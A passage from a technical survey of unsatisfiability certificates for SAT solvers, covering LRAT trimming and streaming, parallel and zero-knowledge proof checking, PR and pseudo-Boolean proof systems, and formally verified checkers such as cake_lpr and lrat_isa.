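Pollitt and colleagues found that writing LRAT instead of DRAT slowed CaDiCaL by about 5 per cent on the 127 problems that the 2022 SAT Competition had shown to be unsatisfiable. That figure excludes the time to store the larger files, because the researchers discarded the output. With direct LRAT, the whole process from solving to the final check took 30 per cent longer on average than solving alone. It took 125 per cent longer with FRAT and 180 per cent longer with DRAT and conversion.

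Part of the gain comes from a new tool, lrat-trim. It follows the hints backwards from the empty clause, marks every clause it reaches and drops the rest. drat-trim has to propagate to find which clauses a step depends on, but lrat-trim reads only clause numbers, not the literals or the original formula. It often shrinks a proof to between a third and a half of its size, though some proofs shrank to 1 per cent and others needed 80 per cent or more of their clauses.

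Pollitt breaks down the total times given earlier for one benchmark, a sudoku problem:

| Route | Proof size | After trimming | Solving | Converting or trimming | Final check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAT, converted by drat-trim | 21 GB | 13 GB | 4,801 s | 5,639 s | 812 s | 11,252 s |
| LRAT, not trimmed | 70 GB | – | 5,100 s | – | 3,819 s | 8,919 s |
| LRAT, trimmed by lrat-trim | 70 GB | 18 GB | 5,100 s | 263 s | 900 s | 6,263 s |

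The hints more than triple the file size, but they cut the processing time between solving and the final check from an hour and a half to under five minutes.

### Checking while the solver runs

lrat-trim normally has to hold the whole proof in memory, because it cannot tell which clauses matter until it has seen the end. It can also check forwards, testing each clause as it reads it and dropping clauses as soon as the proof deletes them. Forward checking takes longer, since it includes all the useless clauses, but it needs no more memory than the solver did.

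It also means that the proof never has to be stored in a file. The solver can send each line straight to a checker, so that, as Lammich points out, solving and checking happen at the same time and the certificate takes up no disk space. Storage can be a problem. In experiments by Pollitt and colleagues, one machine corrupted several proofs when it had to write many at once. DRAT is poorly suited to streaming because drat-trim works backwards from the end of the proof, and Schreiber (2024), in *Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking*, adds that a DRAT checker would probably be too slow to keep up with the solver. The disadvantage of streaming is that it leaves no certificate for anyone else to check.

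### Certificates from thousands of cores

The fastest general-purpose parallel solvers run many copies of a solver on the same formula and let them exchange learned clauses. A step in one copy can then depend on a clause that another copy learned, so no copy's log is a complete proof. Merging the logs in DRAT has worked badly. In Schreiber's tests, drat-trim ran out of time on 32 of 97 proofs from Gimsatul, a parallel solver that writes a single DRAT proof.

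Clause numbers make it easier to merge proofs from several solvers. In a method that Dawn Michaelson and colleagues published in 2023 and extended in 2025, each solver uses its own series of numbers. With four solvers, one might use 101, 105, 109 and so on, and the next 102, 106, 110. Each clause's number is unique and identifies the solver that learned it. Once some solver derives the empty clause, all of them go back through their logs. If a solver needed a clause that another solver learned, it sends that solver a request. The needed steps go into a single proof.

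*A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* (Götz, Dörr and Schreiber, 2026) reports that on 1,520 cores, assembling the proof took about as long as solving on average, and checking it took about twice as long. Adding cores makes this worse, because the proof grows but a single process still has to write it and another has to check it.

Schreiber instead gives every solver its own checker, which works during the run. When a checker accepts a clause, it attaches a signature, a 128-bit number computed from the clause, the formula and a secret key that only the checkers hold. If another solver imports the clause, its checker recomputes the signature and, if it matches, accepts the clause without a proof. Users therefore don't have to trust the code that passes clauses between machines. A checker would accept a corrupted clause only if the signature matched by chance,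 and Schreiber puts the probability of that at about 1 in 10³⁸. Users do have to trust about 1,000 lines of code, compared with 40,000 for CaDiCaL and more than 300,000 for the communication library.

On 400 problems from the 2023 competition, this method had a median overhead of 37 to 42 per cent over unchecked solving, which barely changed between 76 and 2,432 cores. Producing and checking a single combined proof had a median overhead of 233 per cent on 76 cores and an estimated 657 per cent on 1,216, extrapolated from proof sizes because the proofs were too large to keep. The signed version used about 60 per cent more memory on the median problem at the largest scale. The method has since become faster. *Real-time Proof Checking for Distributed Incremental SAT Solving*, by Götz and colleagues, reports an overhead of roughly 21 per cent on non-trivial problems for the latest version (Schreiber,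 Fleury and colleagues, 2026).

Like all streaming, this leaves no certificate behind. Götz and colleagues therefore designed PalRUP, in which each solver writes its own file and the files together form the proof. Besides the clauses the solver learned, each file lists those it imported. Checking has three stages:

1. One checker per file tests the learned clauses and accepts the imported ones provisionally.
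2. Each imported clause goes to the checker responsible for the solver that learned it, which the clause's number identifies.
3. That checker confirms that the clause is among those it has tested.

PalRUP requires every hint to be a smaller number than that of the clause it supports. Without this rule, two solvers could justify false clauses by citing each other's clauses in a circle.

The largest proof in their experiments was 2 tebibytes, for a formula with only 273 variables. On 3,072 cores, solving took 258 seconds and checking took 127. For problems that took more than a minute to solve, checking added an average of 11 per cent with 48 cores and 48 per cent with 3,072, on top of 13 to 24 per cent for writing the proof. Götz and colleagues estimate that the total overhead is two to three times that of checking during the run. The proofs are also large because nothing trims them yet. On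 768 cores, the median PalRUP proof was 33 gibibytes, compared with 1.2 gibibytes for a combined proof.

### Checking a proof without seeing it

Sometimes the owner of a proof does not want to publish it. A proof about a chip may reveal details of the design, and a proof from a commercial solver may reveal how the solver searches. A zero-knowledge protocol lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true while keeping the proof secret. In 2022 Ning Luo and colleagues presented ZKUNSAT, the first practical protocol of this kind for unsatisfiability.

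Both parties know the formula. The prover encodes each clause of the proof as a polynomial whose roots stand for the clause's literals, and commits to it cryptographically, which hides the clause and prevents later changes to it. For every step, the prover secretly selects two earlier clauses, and the two parties run an algebraic test that succeeds only if the new clause follows from them by resolution. At the end they confirm that the last clause is empty. The protocol does not search, so the proof must list every resolution step. LRAT hints supply these steps, since the hints for a RUP step, read backwards, give a chain of resolutions.

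ZKUNSAT accepts only one resolution step per line, so the prover has to split each chain and commit to every intermediate clause. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, found that this uses most of the memory. Checking whole chains would save that memory but reveal each chain's length to the verifier. They therefore give every chain the same publicly known length, splitting long chains and padding short ones with steps that resolve a clause with itself, which the protocol's relaxed form of resolution allows. The verifier then learns only the number of chains, their common length and the size of the largest clause. The prover has to choose the length without looking at the proof and use only one length per proof, because comparing several runs could reveal the original lengths.

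Karthikeyan and colleagues tested this on 510 proofs that CaDiCaL had written and lrat-trim had trimmed. With 32 gigabytes of memory for each party, the original protocol handled 220 and ran out of memory on the other 290. Using chains of length 16 raised the number handled to 357. Chains of length 32 needed less memory, but the padding took so much time that only 339 proofs finished within the limit of about seven hours.

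These proofs are small by current standards. Karthikeyan and colleagues chose problems from the 2002 SAT Competition because recent problems tend to produce much larger proofs, and the protocol would handle even fewer of those. As configured for the tests, the software allows at most 2,097,152 clauses, including those of the formula.

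## Why are some certificates so long, and what shortens them?

Two lines are enough to certify the four clauses used in earlier sections, while the certificate for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, covered in a later section, takes up about 200 terabytes. A certificate's length depends on the rules its steps may use. Some formulas have only enormous certificates under one set of rules but quite short ones under another. The rules also affect solving time, because a solver that logs every step of its search needs at least as many steps as the shortest proof those rules allow.

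### Pigeons and holes

The standard example is the pigeonhole formula, which describes n + 1 pigeons sitting in n holes with no two pigeons in the same hole. Take four pigeons, A to D, and three holes, and let A₁ mean that pigeon A is in hole 1. The formula has two kinds of clause:

- for each pigeon, a clause such as A₁ ∨ A₂ ∨ A₃, which puts the pigeon in at least one hole, and
- for each hole and each pair of pigeons, a clause such as ¬A₁ ∨ ¬B₁, which keeps the two from sharing the hole.

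That makes 4 + 18 = 22 clauses. With 100 holes there are 505,101.

The pigeonhole formula encodes the claim that n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes with no two sharing a hole. A simple counting argument shows that this is impossible, but Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with n. Counting is hard to do in resolution because a clause can only express that at least one of its literals is true.

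RUP steps do not help. *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables* (Buss and Thapen, 2019) shows that if a clause passes RUP, resolution can derive that clause, or part of it, in no more steps than the formula has literals. A certificate with only RUP steps is therefore also exponentially long, and a solver that only learns clauses needs exponential time. Grosof, Zhang and Heule ran CaDiCaL and Kissat for up to ten minutes per formula in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle* (2022) and found that the solvers' proofs did grow exponentially.

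Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that new variables make short proofs possible. His proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in that hole, it moves into the removed pigeon's hole. With four pigeons, the new variable A′₁ stands for A₁ ∨ (A₃ ∧ D₁), which means that pigeon A is in hole 1 after the move if it was there before, or if it was in hole 3 and D was in hole 1. The proof uses definitions like this one to derive the pigeonhole formula for three pigeons and two holes, then repeats the step until two pigeons have to share one hole.

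The number of clauses in Cook's proof for n holes grows with n⁴. Grosof and colleagues reduced this to n³ by adding more new variables, which express "at most one pigeon in this hole" in fewer clauses. For 100 holes, Cook's proof adds 26,169,100 clauses and theirs adds 2,456,527, which is about five times the number in the formula.

Both are valid DRAT proofs because RAT steps can introduce definitions, but ordinary solvers do not find them. Buss and Thapen knew of no broadly applicable method for choosing useful definitions.

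A few specialised solvers introduce new variables automatically. One is pgbdd, which represents formulas as binary decision diagrams (graphs of yes/no choices). Tan, Heule and Myreen (2023), in *Verified Propagation Redundancy and Compositional UNSAT Checking in CakeML*, ran it on the mutilated chessboard, a board with two opposite corners removed, which dominoes cannot cover exactly. On a 100 by 100 board, pgbdd took an hour and wrote a proof of 9.5 million steps, which a verified checker accepted in 44 seconds. But on pigeonhole formulas, its proofs are shorter than Cook's only when there are about 128 holes or more.

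### Assuming a clause "without loss of generality"

Propagation redundancy, or PR, allows short proofs of the pigeonhole formula without any new variables. Heule, Kiesl and Biere (2019), in *Strong Extension-Free Proof Systems*, define it as follows. Let F be the current formula, C the clause to add, and α the assignment that makes every literal of C false and sets no other variable. Write F|α for what remains of F under α, after removing the clauses that α makes true and crossing out the false literals in the others. Then C is propagation redundant if there is an assignment ω, called the witness, such that

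1. ω makes C true, and
2. every clause of F|ω passes the RUP test against F|α.

If a solution of F violates C, it agrees with α, so it satisfies F|α and therefore, by the second condition, F|ω. Overwriting that solution with the values in ω gives an assignment that satisfies both F and C, so adding C is safe. Mathematicians reason this way when they write "without loss of generality, assume C". RAT is the special case in which ω differs from α only in the value of the pivot. With PR, the witness ω can change several variables at once, including some that do not occur in C.

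Suppose we want to assume that D is in hole 3. If D is in hole 1 and A is in hole 3, they can swap places, so we may add the clause ¬A₃ ∨ ¬D₁. Here α makes A₃ and D₁ true. The witness ω makes them false and makes A₁ and D₃ true. The swap could only break clauses about the other two pigeons:

| Clause | What remains under ω | Clause that implies it under α |
|---|---|---|
| ¬A₁ ∨ ¬B₁ | ¬B₁ | ¬B₁ ∨ ¬D₁, since D was in hole 1 |
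| ¬A₁ ∨ ¬C₁ | ¬C₁ | ¬C₁ ∨ ¬D₁, since D was in hole 1 |
| ¬B₃ ∨ ¬D₃ | ¬B₃ | ¬A₃ ∨ ¬B₃, since A was in hole 3 |
| ¬C₃ ∨ ¬D₃ | ¬C₃ | ¬A₃ ∨ ¬C₃, since A was in hole 3 |

The witness either satisfies every other clause or leaves it unchanged, so ¬A₃ ∨ ¬D₁ is propagation redundant. The whole proof then takes 12 lines:

- **Six PR clauses** like this one rule out that A, B or C is in hole 3 while D is in hole 1 or 2.
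- **¬A₃, ¬B₃ and ¬C₃** now pass RUP. If A were in hole 3, for example, D would have no hole left.
- **¬A₂ ∨ ¬C₁** is a PR clause for the remaining three pigeons and two holes, and ¬A₂ follows from it by RUP.
- **The empty clause** passes RUP, because A has to be in hole 1, which forces both B and C into hole 2.

Tan and colleagues also give a 12-line PR proof of this formula and report that it becomes 264 lines when converted to RAT steps. For larger n, Heule, Kiesl and Biere's proofs stay proportional in size to the formula, and no added clause has more than two literals.

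The format DPR combines PR steps with deletion lines. Each PR step has to include its witness, because a checker has no quick way to find one. In DRAT the pivot already determines the witness. LPR, which Tan and colleagues introduced, adds clause numbers and hints, as LRAT does for DRAT. Let variables 1 to 3 stand for A in holes 1 to 3, 4 to 6 for B, and so on. Clauses 1 to 4 are those for the pigeons. Clauses 5 to 10 cover the pairs AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD in hole 1, and the next twelve do the same for holes 2 and 3. The first PR step is then

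```
23 -3 -10 -3 -10 1 12 0 -5 9 -6 10 -21 17 -22 18 0
```

The new clause is `-3 -10`. The witness starts where the clause's first literal appears again and ends at the first 0. The four groups of hints that follow correspond to the four rows of the table. In `-5 9`, for instance, `-5` refers to clause 5, ¬A₁ ∨ ¬B₁, and `9` refers to clause 9, ¬B₁ ∨ ¬D₁, which justifies what remains of clause 5 after the witness is applied. Any LRAT proof is also a valid LPR proof.

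Checking PR steps directly is much faster than converting them to other formats first. For the formula with 50 holes, SaDiCaL, an experimental solver that searches for PR clauses, found a proof in 102 seconds. Adding the hints and checking the LPR proof took Tan and colleagues another 123 seconds. Converting the same proof to DRAT, then to LRAT, and checking the result took 6,064 seconds.

Buss and Thapen generalised PR to substitution redundancy, or SR, whose witness can also replace one variable by another. A single witness can therefore swap pigeons A and D in every hole. This justifies adding the clause ¬A₃ ∨ D₃, which combines with ¬A₃ ∨ ¬D₃ to give ¬A₃. SR needs only these two added clauses for any number of holes, whereas PR needs a separate clause for each hole that D might be in.

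These stronger rules make proofs harder to trim. A RUP step depends on particular clauses, but *Even shorter proofs without new variables* (2023) points out that the validity of an SR step depends on the whole formula, as it does for RAT and PR. A trimming program therefore has no definite list of premises to follow for these steps.

### Counting with inequalities

Another way to shorten certificates is to replace clauses with statements that can count. VeriPB, a proof format and checker, uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are linear inequalities over variables with the values 0 and 1. The negation ¬x is 1 − x, and the clause x ∨ ¬y becomes x + ¬y ≥ 1. Bogaerts, Gocht and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Dominance and Symmetry Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation*, describe its basic rules, which come from a proof system called cutting planes:

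- **Addition.** A proof may multiply inequalities by positive integers and add them. It may also add l ≥ 0 for any literal l.
- **Division.** Once all coefficients are non-negative, a proof may divide an inequality by a positive integer and round every number up. This is safe because the left-hand side is always a whole number.

Three pigeons and two holes show how this works. For hole 1, the clauses become ¬A₁ + ¬B₁ ≥ 1, ¬A₁ + ¬C₁ ≥ 1 and ¬B₁ + ¬C₁ ≥ 1. Adding them gives

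2¬A₁ + 2¬B₁ + 2¬C₁ ≥ 3.

Dividing by 2 turns the right-hand side into 1.5, which rounds up to 2. So at least two of the three pigeons are outside hole 1, which means A₁ + B₁ + C₁ ≤ 1. The same steps for hole 2 give A₂ + B₂ + C₂ ≤ 1, so the six variables add up to at most 2. But adding the clauses for the pigeons, A₁ + A₂ ≥ 1 and so on, shows that the same sum is at least 3, which is a contradiction.

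With more pigeons, the proof adds them to each hole's inequality one at a time, using one division for each. It uses every clause of the formula exactly once, so the proof is about as long as the formula.

VeriPB also accepts RUP steps, which it extends to inequalities, so a solver can log most of its learned clauses as before. Another rule, redundance-based strengthening, extends SR to inequalities and can introduce new variables. Parity reasoning also takes much less work to certify in VeriPB. According to *Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022), earlier methods based on DRAT had a prohibitive overhead, while checking the VeriPB proofs takes only a constant factor longer than writing them.

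### Symmetry, dominance and optimal values

Symmetry breaking is easy to get wrong. Bogaerts and colleagues give the example of a puzzle in which the player places the numbers 1 to 8 in eight circles so that no two neighbouring circles have consecutive numbers. The diagram looks the same when flipped vertically, so a solver can require A < G for two of the circles. It also looks the same when flipped horizontally, so the solver can instead require A < B. Replacing every number k by 9 − k also turns solutions into solutions, which suggests requiring A ≤ 4. Each requirement is safe by itself, but it is less obvious that all three are safe together. If they are not, a solver that imposes them all may report that a solvable puzzle has no solution.

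A PR or SR witness must produce an assignment that satisfies all the constraints added so far. When symmetries overlap, restoring one constraint may break another, and the proof has to work out how they interact. VeriPB's dominance rule avoids this. The proof first fixes an order on assignments, for example by reading each one as a binary number. It may then add a constraint C if it gives a witness that turns any solution violating C into an assignment that

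- still satisfies the original constraints,
- comes strictly earlier in the order, and
- is no worse if the problem asks for the best solution.

If the new assignment violates C or another constraint that the dominance rule added before, the witness for that constraint produces an even earlier assignment. There are only finitely many assignments, so this process must end with one that satisfies all the constraints. The checker only has to verify that each witness produces an earlier assignment, without carrying out the process itself.

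Deletion requires more care under this rule than in DRAT. Bogaerts and colleagues show that deleting original constraints freely could turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one, because witnesses then have fewer constraints to preserve. VeriPB therefore keeps "core" constraints, initially the original ones, separate from "derived" constraints. IsaSAT relies on this separation, which DRAT lacks. A proof may delete a core constraint if it shows that the redundance rule could add it back. If the goal is only to prove unsatisfiability, the proof may instead delete core constraints freely, as long as it also discards all derived constraints.

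Bogaerts and colleagues added VeriPB logging to BreakID, a program that breaks symmetries in SAT formulas, and tested it on competition benchmarks. This was the first practical way to certify symmetry breaking in general. Certifying large symmetries can still be inefficient, because comparing two assignments as binary numbers in a single inequality requires the coefficients 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, which become huge when there are thousands of variables. *Faster Certified Symmetry Breaking Using Orders With Auxiliary Variables* (2025) extends the system so that the definition of the order used to compare assignments can include extra variables.

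VeriPB can also certify that a solution is optimal, the kind of claim that clasp got wrong (see the first section). Suppose a solver is minimising a cost f and finds a solution with cost v. The proof includes that solution, and the checker confirms its cost. From then on, the proof may use the constraint f ≤ v − 1, which only a better solution can satisfy. If the proof then derives a contradiction, no better solution exists, so v is the minimum.

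Other work brings redundancy rules to MaxSAT, where a solver may violate some clauses at a cost and tries to minimize the total cost. *Redundancy rules for MaxSAT* (2025) gives short proofs of the minimum cost of placing m pigeons in n holes. If m is larger than n, the minimum is m − n, since that many pigeons must go without a hole or share one.

CakePB (`cake_pb`) is the verified counterpart of VeriPB. CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking* describes it as a family of checkers for pseudo-Boolean proofs, with front ends for different kinds of problem and support for both decision and optimisation problems. The annual SAT competitions use it alongside `cake_lpr`, the verified LPR checker. The same project has built separate checkers for formulas that mix clauses with parity constraints and for mixed-integer linear programming, where some variables must be whole numbers and others can be fractional.

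VeriPB's methods also apply beyond SAT. Bogaerts and colleagues used the dominance rule in a solver that looks for the largest group of nodes in a network that are all linked to each other, called a maximum clique. If every neighbour of one node is also a neighbour of another, the solver can often ignore the first node and use the rule to certify that it will still find a clique of the largest size.

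### What stronger rules cannot fix

Unless NP equals coNP, no set of quickly checkable rules gives short certificates for every unsatisfiable formula. Each new system therefore probably has formulas with no short certificate, though proving this for a given system can be very difficult. Pudlák proved in 1997 that some formulas require exponentially long cutting-planes proofs. His result applies to proofs that use only addition and division, not to those that also use VeriPB's rules for adding constraints that do not follow from the formula.

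Nobody has found a family of formulas that provably requires such long proofs in DRAT with new variables. Buss and Thapen show that RAT, PR and SR have the same power as extended resolution once new variables are allowed, meaning that a program can translate proofs between them with at most a polynomial increase in length. DRAT can therefore already handle, in principle, every formula that PR can. PR's practical advantages are that its proofs can be much shorter, as in the 12-line example, and that a solver can look for them without inventing definitions.

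Allowing clause deletion can also shorten proofs. Buss and Thapen prove that, without new variables or deletion, RAT needs exponentially long proofs for a version of the pigeonhole formula with hole numbers in binary, while PR has short ones. RAT also has short proofs if deletion is allowed, still without new variables.

Even when a short proof exists, finding it can be much harder than checking it. In 2019 Atserias and Müller proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can find resolution proofs in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Göös, Koroth, Mertz and Pitassi extended this result to cutting planes a year later. In experiments, SaDiCaL took one minute to prove the mutilated chessboard of size 18 unsolvable, and the verified checker took five seconds to check the proof. On the board of size 19, SaDiCaL had not found a proof after 10,000 seconds.

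## Why should anyone trust the checker?

A checker is also a program, so it can have bugs. The strongest safeguard is a machine-checked proof that the checker never accepts a certificate for a formula that has a solution. The main example is cake_lpr, whose proof extends to the checker's machine code.

Without such a proof, users have to rely on the checker being short enough to inspect. But short programs have bugs too, and in November 2026 Philipp described three widely used checkers that accept certificates of unsatisfiability for satisfiable formulas.

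### Certificates that should have failed

One of the three is lrat-check, an LRAT checker that comes with drat-trim. Take the clauses x ∨ y and ¬x ∨ y, which both hold whenever y is true:

```
p cnf 2 2
1 2 0
-1 2 0
```

The false certificate is a single line:

```
3 0 0
```

This line adds clause 3, which has no literals and no hints. A correct checker has nothing to assume and no clause to look up, so it finds no contradiction and rejects the line. lrat-check accepts it and reports the certificate as verified. The algorithm that Cruz-Filipe and colleagues published with the LRAT format handles this case separately, rejecting an empty clause if the hints have produced nothing. lrat-check also accepts some empty clauses whose hints never reach a contradiction. Philipp's tests found 229 cases of this defect.

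Version 0.2.0 of lrat-trim accepts an invalid proof that the clauses x ∨ ¬x and ¬x are unsatisfiable, although both hold when x is false. The certificate is `3 0 1 2 0`, which adds the empty clause with clauses 1 and 2 as hints. Clause 1 is a tautology (true under every assignment). Neither of its literals is false when the checker reaches it, so it doesn't force a value for x, and the step should fail. lrat-trim accepts the step as if clause 1 had forced x to be true, which would make clause 2 false.

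The third defect is that drat-trim reads any number starting with a zero as octal (base 8), in which 010 means eight. A formula with the two clauses `8 0` and `-010 0` requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, which is easy to satisfy. But drat-trim reads the second clause as `-8 0`, which contradicts the first, so it accepts a proof consisting only of the empty clause.

Philipp reported the lrat-trim and drat-trim defects to their maintainers on 18 November. By 21 November, the lrat-trim maintainer had confirmed the defect in the latest release, and the development version already rejected the certificate. The drat-trim report had received no answer. Someone had already reported the lrat-check defect, a regression of an earlier fix, and proposed a repair.

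A working solver is unlikely to write any of these files, but people use checkers because solvers sometimes don't work. A solver that fails to record its hints could well write an empty clause without any. It also matters how much of the program a proof covers. A proof that the checking algorithm is correct would rule out the first two errors, but not the third, drat-trim's misreading of the input file.

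### What the cake_lpr theorem guarantees

cake_lpr checks certificates in the LPR format, which includes LRAT. When it accepts one, it prints the line `s VERIFIED UNSAT`. Tan and colleagues proved a theorem about what happens when someone runs the program on an x64 processor, the usual kind in PCs and servers, under standard assumptions about the machine:

- The program terminates without crashing, though it may run out of memory.
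- It changes nothing in the file system apart from printing text.
- If it prints `s VERIFIED UNSAT`, then the first file named on the command line exists, its contents parse as a formula in the DIMACS format, and no assignment satisfies that formula.

The last guarantee doesn't depend on where the certificate came from. If cake_lpr prints the line, the formula is unsatisfiable, even if a faulty solver, a faulty converter or an attacker wrote the certificate.

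The theorem doesn't cover rejections. If cake_lpr does not print the line, the formula may have a solution, or the certificate may be wrong or incomplete. A program that rejected everything would satisfy the theorem. So would a checker with a hidden trigger that makes it reject valid certificates, as Philipp points out about a similar theorem. When a checker wrongly rejects a certificate, users lose a result but don't get a false one. Running the checker on many known certificates usually exposes such failures.

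### From the rules to the machine code

The proof is in HOL4, a proof assistant. It relies on CakeML, a programming language whose meaning is defined precisely inside HOL4, so that people can prove theorems there about what a CakeML program does. Tan and colleagues worked from the mathematics to the program in stages:

1. They defined formulas, unsatisfiability and the propagation redundancy (PR) rule as plain mathematics, with clauses as sets of literals. They then proved that a formula with a valid PR proof has no solution.
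2. They wrote the checking algorithm as a function on lists of integers that returns yes or no, and proved that whenever it returns yes, a valid PR proof exists.
3. They rewrote the slowest parts with arrays and other fast data structures, and added the code that reads files and prints results. They proved that this program is a correct implementation of the algorithm.
4. They compiled the program with the CakeML compiler, which has its own proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the source program.

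Together, these results prove the theorem about the finished program. If the machine code prints its line, the source program would have printed it too. This means the algorithm returned yes, so a valid proof exists and the formula is unsatisfiable.

The third stage matters because it is easy to make mistakes in optimisations. For a RAT or PR step, the checker has to find every clause that the step might break. To save time, cake_lpr records the lowest-numbered clause in which each literal occurs and skips earlier clauses. If that number were too high, the checker could miss a clause and accept a false step. Ordinary tests might not reveal this error, since most solver proofs contain few such steps, but the checker's correctness proof rules it out.

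Some things remain in the trusted base. According to CakeML, they are:

- the definitions in the theorem, including those of the input parser and of an unsatisfiable formula,
- the model of the machine, which describes its instructions, its memory layout and the calls that read and write files, and
- HOL4 itself, meaning its logic, its small kernel and the computer it runs on.

A sceptical reader has to study only the definitions and the statement of the theorem. The reader does not have to read the proof, because the kernel has checked every step. The proof also establishes that the compiler is correct, so the reader does not have to take that on trust.

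### A certificate checked in pieces

Checking a very large certificate takes many machines, and the separate checks must together cover the whole proof. Tan and colleagues extended cake_lpr to handle this. A short summary proof lists the main steps, and each run of the checker confirms a range of them using its own detailed certificate. A final run checks that the ranges cover every step. For example, the ranges 0–2, 4–8, 2–4 and 8–12 cover all the steps from 0 to 12.

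The most likely mistake here is human error, such as copying an outdated file to one of the machines. Each run therefore prints an MD5 hash (a short fingerprint) of the formula and the summary proof, and the final run compares the hashes. Tan and colleagues proved that if all the runs succeed, the combined result is correct. To their knowledge, this was the first such theorem to cover several separate runs of a checker. It assumes that users set up each machine properly. The hashes guard only against accidents, and the theorem does not cover MD5's resistance to forgery.

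They tried this on a known result about sequences of +1 and −1, a case of the Erdős discrepancy problem. The summary proof had 5,226 lines. Checking took 3,872 seconds on one thread and 60 seconds on 128. The speed-up was nearly proportional to the number of threads up to 32, then tapered off, probably because a few large pieces took longer to check than the rest.

### How far the other proofs reach

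Other verified checkers have proofs that stop earlier:

| Checker | Proof assistant | What the proof covers | What else users have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coq checker (2017) | Coq, now Rocq | the algorithm | its translation into OCaml, the OCaml compiler, file reading |
| ACL2 checker (2017) | ACL2 | the Lisp code that ACL2 runs | ACL2's fast data structures, the Lisp system, file reading |
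| GRATchk | Isabelle | the algorithm | its translation into executable code, the compiler, file reading |
| lrat_isa | Isabelle | the LLVM code, including the DIMACS parser | the LLVM compiler, a small C program |
| Lean core's checker | Lean | the checking function | Lean's compiler and runtime |
| cake_lpr | HOL4 | the machine code, including reading and printing | the machine model |

Every row also depends on the proof assistant and on the definitions in the theorem.

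Before Cruz-Filipe and colleagues built two checkers in 2017, one in Coq and one in ACL2, verified checkers for RUP and DRAT had been too slow for practical use. The Coq checker's correctness theorem holds for every formula and every preprocessed certificate (the "oracle"), so preprocessing errors cannot cause a false acceptance. However, Coq translates the checker into OCaml to run it, and no proof covers that translation. ACL2 can run its verified code directly, but the checker's speed depends on data structures it modifies in place, and users have to trust ACL2's implementation of them.

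Lammich developed GRAT independently at about the same time. It adds hints to DRAT proofs much as LRAT does. With three checkers in three proof assistants, an error in one assistant's kernel was less likely to go unnoticed.

Lammich later wrote lrat_isa, and *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* proves it correct down to LLVM code, a low-level language that an ordinary compiler then turns into machine code. The proof does not cover the small C program that loads the formula, supplies the certificate and prints the verdict. It makes no assumption about what data the certificate-reading function returns, so a garbled certificate is harmless, but a mistake in printing the verdict could mislead the user. Philipp found this kind of gap in a checker that AI agents had written. A version with two exit calls swapped still passed verification, yet it printed "verified" for every certificate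 it rejected. Unlike lrat_isa's proof, cake_lpr's theorem covers the printed verdict.

Lean's core library also contains an LRAT checker, which Lean's `bv_decide` command uses. The checker's soundness lemma proves that if it returns "true", the formula is unsatisfiable (Szeider, 2026, *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*). For large certificates, Lean runs the checker as compiled code, and the kernel accepts the result as an axiom without repeating the computation. Users therefore have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, neither of which has been proved correct.

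Researchers disagree about whether cake_lpr's parser counts as verified. Tan and colleagues describe it as verified, and the machine code follows the parser's definition in HOL4. They also proved that if the program prints a formula in DIMACS format and parses the result, it gets the same formula back. Lammich considers this only a sanity check. The proof doesn't cover text that the printer would never produce, such as `-010`, so a reader has to examine the parser's definition to see how it treats such text.

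lrat_isa's theorem instead refers to a separate grammar of the format, which consists of about a dozen short definitions. Lammich proved that no file has two readings under this grammar. It requires the first digit of every variable to be between 1 and 9, so the file with `-010` is not a valid formula and lrat_isa cannot accept it. This seems the better solution, because a grammar is easier to compare with the format's description than a parser is. But the grammar is still a definition that somebody has to read and agree with.

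### Speed and the size of the trusted base

Szeider ran several checkers on one 276-megabyte certificate, which proves a bound on a Ramsey number:

| Checker | CPU time | Memory | Verified down to |
|---|---|---|---|
| lrat_isa | 0.72 s | 0.03 GB | LLVM code |
| lrat-check | 2.77 s | 0.04 GB | not verified |
| cake_lpr | 8.26 s | 8.93 GB | machine code |
| Lean core's checker, in Szeider's tool | 10.8 s | 1.58 GB | Lean function |

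The comparison isn't quite even, because lrat_isa and the Lean tool read the compact binary form of the certificate, while the other two read text. The Lean tool also produces a theorem rather than just a verdict, and the Lean process itself takes up about 1.5 gigabytes of the memory it uses.

The fastest program in the table is verified. A correctness proof adds nothing to the running time, since the kernel checks it once, before anyone uses the program, and it can even justify shortcuts. When the verified checker lrat_isa reads a hinted clause, it counts the literals that are not false and doesn't test whether the remaining one is already true. Skipping that test saves a lookup in the innermost loop, and Lammich proved that it is safe. On 151 certificates from CaDiCaL, lrat-trim, a highly optimised unverified checker, took 16 per cent more computing time in total than lrat_isa.

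Lammich spent about 40 hours on prototypes in C++ to find out which optimisations mattered, and about 200 more on the verified version.

cake_lpr needed more than 11 times as much CPU time as lrat_isa on Szeider's certificate. It reads only text, and it manages memory with a garbage collector. The user has to fix its memory limit in advance, and it tends to use whatever it gets. In Lammich's tests it ran alongside the solver with a 16-gigabyte heap and failed on 13 of the 151 problems. Six runs ran out of memory, one ran out of time, and six failed on the input file, probably because cake_lpr interprets the DIMACS format more strictly.

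Whether these differences matter depends on how long the solver takes. In the same tests, running lrat_isa alongside the solver took 10 per cent longer than solving alone, compared with 43 per cent for cake_lpr. Szeider also tested a 58.7-gigabyte certificate that had taken 294 minutes to produce, which cake_lpr checked in 43 minutes and lrat-check in just under 11.

For routine use, lrat_isa is therefore probably the best choice, if one accepts trusting the LLVM compiler and using certificates that contain only RUP steps. cake_lpr removes the compiler from the trusted base and also accepts RAT and PR steps. Tan and colleagues consider compiler errors of this kind unlikely, but for a mathematical result that others will build on, ruling them out is worth another half hour of checking. One can also run both checkers, and a compiler error would then go undetected only if it coincided with an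 error in cake_lpr's trusted base.

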